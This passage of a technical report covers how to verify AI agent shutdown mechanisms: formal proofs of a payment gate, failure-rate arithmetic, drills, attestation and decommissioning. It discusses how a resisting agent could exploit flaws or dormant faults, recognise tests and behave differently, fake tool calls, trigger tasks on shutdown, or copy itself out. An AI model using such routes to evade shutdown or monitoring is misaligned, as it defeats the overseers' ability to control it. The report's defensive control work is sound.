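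Nora Ammann, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, it can show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, it might be enough to check whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. That test would wrongly rule out some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating the body. She also recommended monitoring the real system and switching to a backup controller if its behaviour departs from the model.

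In the discussion that followed, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware". He objected that its supporters limit it to closed, well-understood domains when they defend its feasibility, but when they argue for its importance, they say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. He also thought that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection fails for a conditional guarantee, because monitoring can reveal that an assumption no longer holds, for example if the gate's clock starts running slow.

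Omohundro replied that a gatekeeper between the neural network and the world would check each proposed action, so nobody would have to prove anything about the network itself. A DNA machine's gatekeeper would refuse any sequence missing from a list that a safety board had approved, rather than judge whether a new sequence was dangerous. Another participant asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI won't exploit it. Ammann had already said she didn't think the approach was promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended.

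AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that computers can check, so finding proofs is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Building the world model is still hard. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which systems learn a model and measure the error introduced by simplifying it. But in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey drawing on 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't make a model safe to rely on, because errors in what a system observes or remembers can still lead to unsafe decisions.

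A shutdown guarantee avoids much of this difficulty. The rule "no payments after the stop" doesn't require a definition of harm, and the model has to cover only a gate, a bank, a clock and the people who hold keys. The critics' case is strongest against proofs that an agent will do no harm while it runs. Their doubts about modelling people still apply to the key holders, and the guarantee still depends on whether the real equipment matches its description.

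### Putting a number on the guarantee

An engineering guarantee can be worthwhile without being certain. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The firm can also give a conditional guarantee a failure rate if it can estimate how often each assumption fails.

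Suppose the guarantee rests on five assumptions, each of which fails 1% of the time. The chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so the guarantee fails at most 5% of the time, however the failures are related. If they are independent, the figure is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%, and if they always happen together, it is 1%. The 5% limit doesn't account for any assumption the firm forgot to list.

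A second barrier can greatly reduce the risk. If the gate and the bank's cancellation of the key each fail 5% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But if both stop orders go out from the bookkeeper's laptop, and the laptop is out of action 1% of the time, neither order can be sent during that time, so the overall failure rate is at least 1%.

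| Arrangement | Highest chance that every barrier fails |
|---|---|
| One barrier with five assumptions | 5% |
| Two independent barriers | 0.25% |
| Two barriers that share one assumption | About 1.16% |
| Three barriers that share one assumption | About 1.01% |

In the last two rows, each barrier also has four assumptions of its own, which fail independently of the other barriers' assumptions. Adding a third barrier hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the laptop. Letting a manager call the bank from a separate phone would help more.

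A guarantee can also weaken the longer a system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if a world model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for *n* steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.01% per step, this minimum is about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. Ammann therefore suggests verifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again.

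These calculations are less reliable when the agent resists. A flaw that causes a failure in 1% of ordinary stops could cause one every time if the agent knows how to trigger it. The agent can also be the shared cause of failures in separate barriers. If there is a 2% chance that it can break any software the firm might use, the chance that two software barriers both fail could be at least 2%, even if different companies wrote them. A relay that cuts the agent's power when renewals stop would be a better second barrier if the agent can't reach any software that controls the relay, because skill at breaking software wouldn't help the agent defeat it.

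## Verifying that a stop mechanism works

A firm can put a failure rate on its stop mechanism only if it has evidence that each part works. Proofs, tests and drills examine different parts, so a good result from one of them can hide a fault somewhere else. For the office agent, the firm has four separate questions to answer:

1. Is the gate's decision logic correct, so that it never releases a payment after a stop order?
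2. Does the program that is actually running follow that logic?
3. Does every payment pass through the gate?
4. Does the whole system, including the bookkeeper and the bank, stop in time?

### Checking the logic

Ordinary testing tries some sequences of requests, approvals and cancellations, but a flaw may appear only in a sequence that nobody tried. Model checking checks every possible sequence on a simplified description of the gate. A program starts from the gate's first state, applies every event that could happen next, and repeats this from each new state until it finds no new states. If a state breaks a rule, the program shows which events led to it.

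Khan described his gate, SoundGate, in TLA+, a language for specifying systems so that software can check them. The largest check covered four runs with three actions each. Each run can be in 93 states, so four runs have 93⁴ = 74,805,201 combined states. The checker went through all of them in about 29 minutes and found no violation. It identifies states by short codes, and it estimated a 0.2% chance that two states had shared a code, which could have made it skip one. A fifth run would raise the total to about 7 billion states, so this method can't cover a gate that handles thousands of runs.

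A mathematical proof can cover any number of runs. It shows that the rules hold when the gate starts and that no single event can break them, so they hold after any sequence of events. Software checks every step of the proof. Khan proved SoundGate's rules this way, and used a second tool, Verus, to prove them for a description that follows the gate's code line by line.

These proofs show that the logic satisfies Khan's rules, but not that the rules are sufficient. The rules only forbid releases, so a gate that refused everything would satisfy them all. Khan had to test separately that SoundGate releases legitimate payments. The proofs also don't show that anyone will ever decide on a held request, or that the person approving it has good judgement.

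A theorem can also be trivially true, for example because the situation it describes never arises. Dobrin and Chmiel guarded against this when they checked a description of their safety kernel with Z3, a program that searches for counterexamples. They used Z3 to prove that no request can pass a gate set to fail closed unless the kernel has allowed it and the connection has worked. They then confirmed that the description also includes a gate that fails open, so the theorem isn't true merely because the description rules out failing open.

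### From the description to the running program

The real program may differ from the description, so Khan fed the same random operations to both and compared their answers and stored records after each one. The two agreed on all 12 million operations. For the smallest case, two runs with two actions each, he compared them on every operation in each of the 729 possible states and found no differences. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because a larger case could contain a difference that the random operations never reached.

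Khan found and fixed two faults that earlier tests had missed. Randomised testing showed that the gate could release the same held payment twice. Model checking showed that it could record a rejection for a payment it had already released. Khan also planted five errors in the code to test his checks. The comparison caught four. A tool that runs the real code in every possible order caught the fifth, which mattered only when an approval and a cancellation arrived together.

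SoundGate's proofs do not cover the compiler, the standard library, the operating system or the disk. Khan argues that a fault in one of these would usually lose or delay a request, which is safe. When he sent the gate 180,000 malformed messages, none led to a release. But he accepts that some faults could be dangerous, such as one that changed a refusal into a release on its way back to the harness.

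Dobrin and Chmiel verified some of their real code directly with Kani, a tool that checks a function for every possible input. They completed four proofs about a function that decides whether software may contact the safety kernel again after recent failures. The function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs, and an ordinary test also covers them all. The proofs don't cover the kernel's decisions about which actions to allow, or the code that signs and checks its permissions. Dobrin and Chmiel tested those parts instead, so their claim to have a machine-checked proof of failing closed is narrower than it sounds.

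A program can also diverge from a version that passed its checks. Dobrin and Chmiel wrote the kernel in Python and then rewrote it in Rust. The two versions gave identical results on 1,000 test requests, except for details such as timestamps. After launch, a daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that a smaller check before release had missed, and some of these affected the kernel's decisions.

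Even a perfect program gives no protection if the machine is running a different one. Attestation is a way to check this:

1. The developer computes a digest of the approved program, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it.
2. The checker sends the machine a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
3. The processor computes the digest of the program it has loaded and signs it together with the random number, using a key built into the hardware.
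4. The checker compares the two digests and raises an alarm if they differ.

The safety kernel has a simpler version, in which a background program compares the digest of the installed software with a signed list. This will catch a wrong version, but it relies on the machine's own report of what it is running. Signed reports from the processor are harder to fake, and a regulator could use them to check that a chip is running its licensing software. They still depend on the secrecy of the chip's key, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against tampering by well-funded attackers, possibly including governments, as an open problem. Attestation also shows only which program is running, so a gate whose approved version has a bug will pass.

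### Finding actions that skip the gate

Khan wrote a tool that scans an agent's code for calls that reach known tools directly instead of through the gate. It finds simple oversights, but it can't scan other companies' software or trace calls that are determined only when the program runs. So the firm still needs the operating system to block every connection except the one to the gate. Khan tested this block with all five Python frameworks. The gate worked as before, and a tool's attempt to connect elsewhere failed.

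Khan's test of file permissions first checks that the operating system is enforcing the rules at all. It forbids all writing, then tries to write a file. If the write succeeds, the test stops, because a later pass would not show that the permissions work.

The office firm can also look for gaps by comparing the gate's log with the bank's. A payment that appears only in the bank's log must have gone around the gate. This can reveal a route that nobody knew about, but only after the money has left.

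The comparison needs a log that nobody can change without being detected. In the safety kernel's log, each signature covers the earlier entries as well as the new one, so someone who has kept an old signature can tell if an entry has since changed or disappeared. An outside auditor can also detect a gate that has started to approve everything, by using the firm's policy to work out what the gate should have decided on each request and comparing this with what it did decide.

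Someone still has to do these checks, and a signed entry can be false. Agents can fake tool calls, as they did in OpenAI's July incident, so the gate itself should record the requests it receives, and the firm should confirm their effects with the bank.

### Timing a real stop

Only a drill on the whole system can show whether it stops in time. For the office agent, a drill could go like this:

1. The firm replaces the model with a simple program that keeps requesting 1p payments to the firm's own account and ignores every stop order.
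2. Someone confirms in the bank's records that the payments are going through.
3. A manager asks the bookkeeper, without warning, to stop the agent.
4. The firm notes when the bank accepted the last payment.
5. It keeps watching for longer than any lease, retry or scheduled job could last.
6. It restarts the agent and checks that the stop mechanism is switched on again.

The stand-in program matters because a real agent might stop making calls. When Liu and colleagues withdrew a live agent's permissions, the agent made no further calls in 3 of 20 runs with a working connection. Those runs couldn't show whether the gates would have refused a call, so the researchers counted them separately. Confirming first that the payments go through also matters, because if they were already failing, their absence after the stop wouldn't show that the stop worked.

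Drills should include fault injection, or deliberately breaking a part to see what happens. When Liu and colleagues isolated one server from its gates, they left the agent's own connection working, because cutting it would have made the agent's calls fail and hidden the problem. They checked the files and the database for effects instead of relying on the gates' replies. They then restored the link and confirmed that the gates refused every call.

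They also compared three ways of deciding whether a withdrawal was complete, using eight staged cases in which only one was. Treating a stored withdrawal message as proof gave the wrong answer in all seven incomplete cases, and waiting for every gate to confirm gave the wrong answer in five. Waiting for the confirmations and also checking for effects over the whole observation period gave the right answer every time. The researchers wrote the cases to test this last method, so its perfect score is unsurprising, but the errors of the other two show that a confirmation can be misleading.

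The office firm should also break its gate, its renewal program and its connection to the bank, one at a time. Khan killed SoundGate in the middle of a run and confirmed that the harness failed closed and that the restarted gate still refused repeats. The firm should also test overload. Dobrin and Chmiel haven't yet established how many requests their kernel can handle before it starts dropping them, or confirmed that it refuses every request it drops.

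The stopping time a drill measures depends on when the drill starts. With a 90-second lease that the firm renews every 30 seconds, the longest time to stop was 112 seconds. If the drill blocks the stop order at a random moment, the lease will have between 60 and 90 seconds left, so the agent will usually stop sooner than that. To test the limit, the firm should order the stop just after a renewal, set the gate's clock 2 seconds slow and delay the last payment by 20 seconds. It should then compare the longest time it measures, not the average, with the limit.

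A quoted stopping time may also cover only some kinds of failure. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that NVIDIA says its Sentry hardware design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Even if that is right, the figure doesn't cover wrong payments the agent makes while staying inside the boundary.

### How often to test

A stop button can break months before anyone needs it, and normal work won't reveal the problem. Safety engineers call this a dormant fault. If faults occur λ times a year, and a test every *T* years finds and fixes them, the average probability that the mechanism will fail when someone needs it is about

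*P* = λ*T*/2

If faults occur at rate λ and tests are *T* apart, the chance that a fault begins between two tests is about λ*T*. On average, the fault begins halfway through the interval and leaves the mechanism broken for the rest of it, so the chance that a stop fails is about λ*T*/2. With 0.01 faults a year, yearly tests give 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, or one failure in 200 stops. Monthly tests give 0.01 × (1/12)/2, or about 0.0004 (one in 2,400).

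The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs are immediate. Suppose instead that a monthly drill can find only 90% of faults, and the rest stay hidden until the firm replaces the system after ten years. The probability is then

0.9 × 0.01 × (1/12)/2 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 10/2 ≈ 0.0004 + 0.005 = 0.0054

This is slightly worse than a complete test once a year. Varying the drill may help more than repeating it, because if the bookkeeper always uses the same button in drills, nobody will find out that the bank has changed its emergency phone number.

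The average is also misleading if an agent can tell when the mechanism is broken. Over five years, the chance of at least one fault is about 5%, however often the firm tests. Moving from yearly to monthly drills shortens the average fault from six months to two weeks, but an agent could exploit a fault in minutes. A better design makes any fault stop the agent, as a failed heartbeat does, because such a fault can't stay hidden.

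### What a clean record is worth

If a stop mechanism has a true failure rate of *p*, the chance that it works in all of *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After *n* trials without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. After 300 such trials, they can say it is below 1%.

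A firm that holds one drill a month would need 25 years to reach that number. After a year, its limit would still be 22% (calculated with the exact formula, because the rule is only approximate for small numbers). Automated tests can establish a much lower limit. Khan's 12 million comparisons put the rate of differences between the description and the real gate below one in 4 million operations.

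The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If an agent adapts, real use will differ from the trials. Suppose a flaw affects one operation in 100 million. Khan's 12 million random operations would have had about an 11% chance of exposing it. An agent that could study the code wouldn't have to search at random, and it would need to find the flaw only once.

Dobrin and Chmiel's tests were closer to a real attack. In one set, they sent 6,240 authorisation requests, many of them forged, and recorded no bypasses. The compiled kernel itself handled 6,038 of these requests. In another set, a program built to escape tried to make 1,000 changes to the AI system that contained it. The kernel refused all 704 changes that targeted safety-critical parts and allowed the 296 harmless ones. With the kill switch on, it refused all 300 further changes, including 91 harmless ones.

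The rule of three, applied to the 704 refusals, would put the failure rate below 0.43%. That limit would be too low, because the attempts weren't a random sample of what a capable agent might do. The company developers who built the kernel chose the types of attack, and they haven't yet commissioned an outside team to try others. They fairly describe the result as evidence about the attacks they tested, not proof that no others would work.

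Tests of an agent's willingness to stop are also less reliable if the agent can recognise them. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a capable agent may recognise monitoring and change its behaviour, and the coding tasks that Biyani and colleagues used for ShutdownMod were easy for other models to identify as tests. If an agent obeys whenever it recognises a drill, even 10,000 drills without resistance can't establish a limit on how often it will resist a real stop. *Safe AI Evaluation* recommends silent monitoring, which keeps the findings from the agent so that it can't learn what the evaluators are looking for. The firm can also keep a record of real stops. Drills with a stand-in program avoid the problem because no model is involved, but they test only the mechanism and can't show whether a real agent would persuade the bookkeeper not to use it.

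### Confirming that an agent is gone

When the firm retires the office agent, it needs to know that the agent won't become active again. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current session, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and all its access rights. After revocation alone, the agent may still be registered with other systems that trust it, which leaves a dormant threat.

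Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) addresses the evidence for such a removal. As Zhu and Wang describe it, the method compares the evidence with a specification of what has to end, covering the agent's authority, execution, commitments and operational state. For the office agent, the specification could look like this:

| What has to end | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Authority: keys, accounts and permissions, including any the agent passed on | The bank, mail system and database all reject a test request that uses the old keys |
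| Execution: the harness, sub-agents and scheduled tasks | None of them is running, even after the firm restarts each machine |
| Commitments: payments and messages that other services have accepted | The bank and the mail system confirm that nothing is pending |
| Operational state: memory, settings and backups | The firm has deleted or archived them, and a restored backup contains no working key |

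*When Does Authorization End?* (2026) separates preventing any future use of a permission from closing down what an agent has already started under it, such as a scheduled payment, so a test that an agent's authority has ended needs to check both.

The order of the shutdown steps also matters. *Safe AI Evaluation* describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so stopping the agent triggers the task. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. To make this possible, the paper's proposed test environment records everything each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved.

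The Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, covers each agent's processes, data and memory. It also calls for agencies to remove or repurpose the tools, logs and other resources used only by that agent. The office firm should archive the logs before removing them, because investigators may need them.

Deleted data can come back. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), researchers deleted a travel itinerary from a personal agent's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. After 11 minutes without anyone using the agent, an entry reappeared. The original conversation and source material were still available, so the system could extract the information again. A single check right after the deletion would have missed this. The firm should also delete the sources and repeat the check after a wait.

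Reviewers have to check the content of the evidence as well as its signatures. Zhu and Wang wrote a separate program to check the records from their shutdown tests. It accepted all 17 genuine records and rejected all 44 that they had altered, even though they had recalculated the digests to make the altered records look intact.

None of this evidence can rule out a copy of the agent on someone else's computer, because the firm can inspect only the places it knows about. The best evidence comes from before the stop. If the operating system blocked every connection except the one through the gate, and the gate logged no transfer large enough to contain the agent's files, the agent probably could not have copied itself out.
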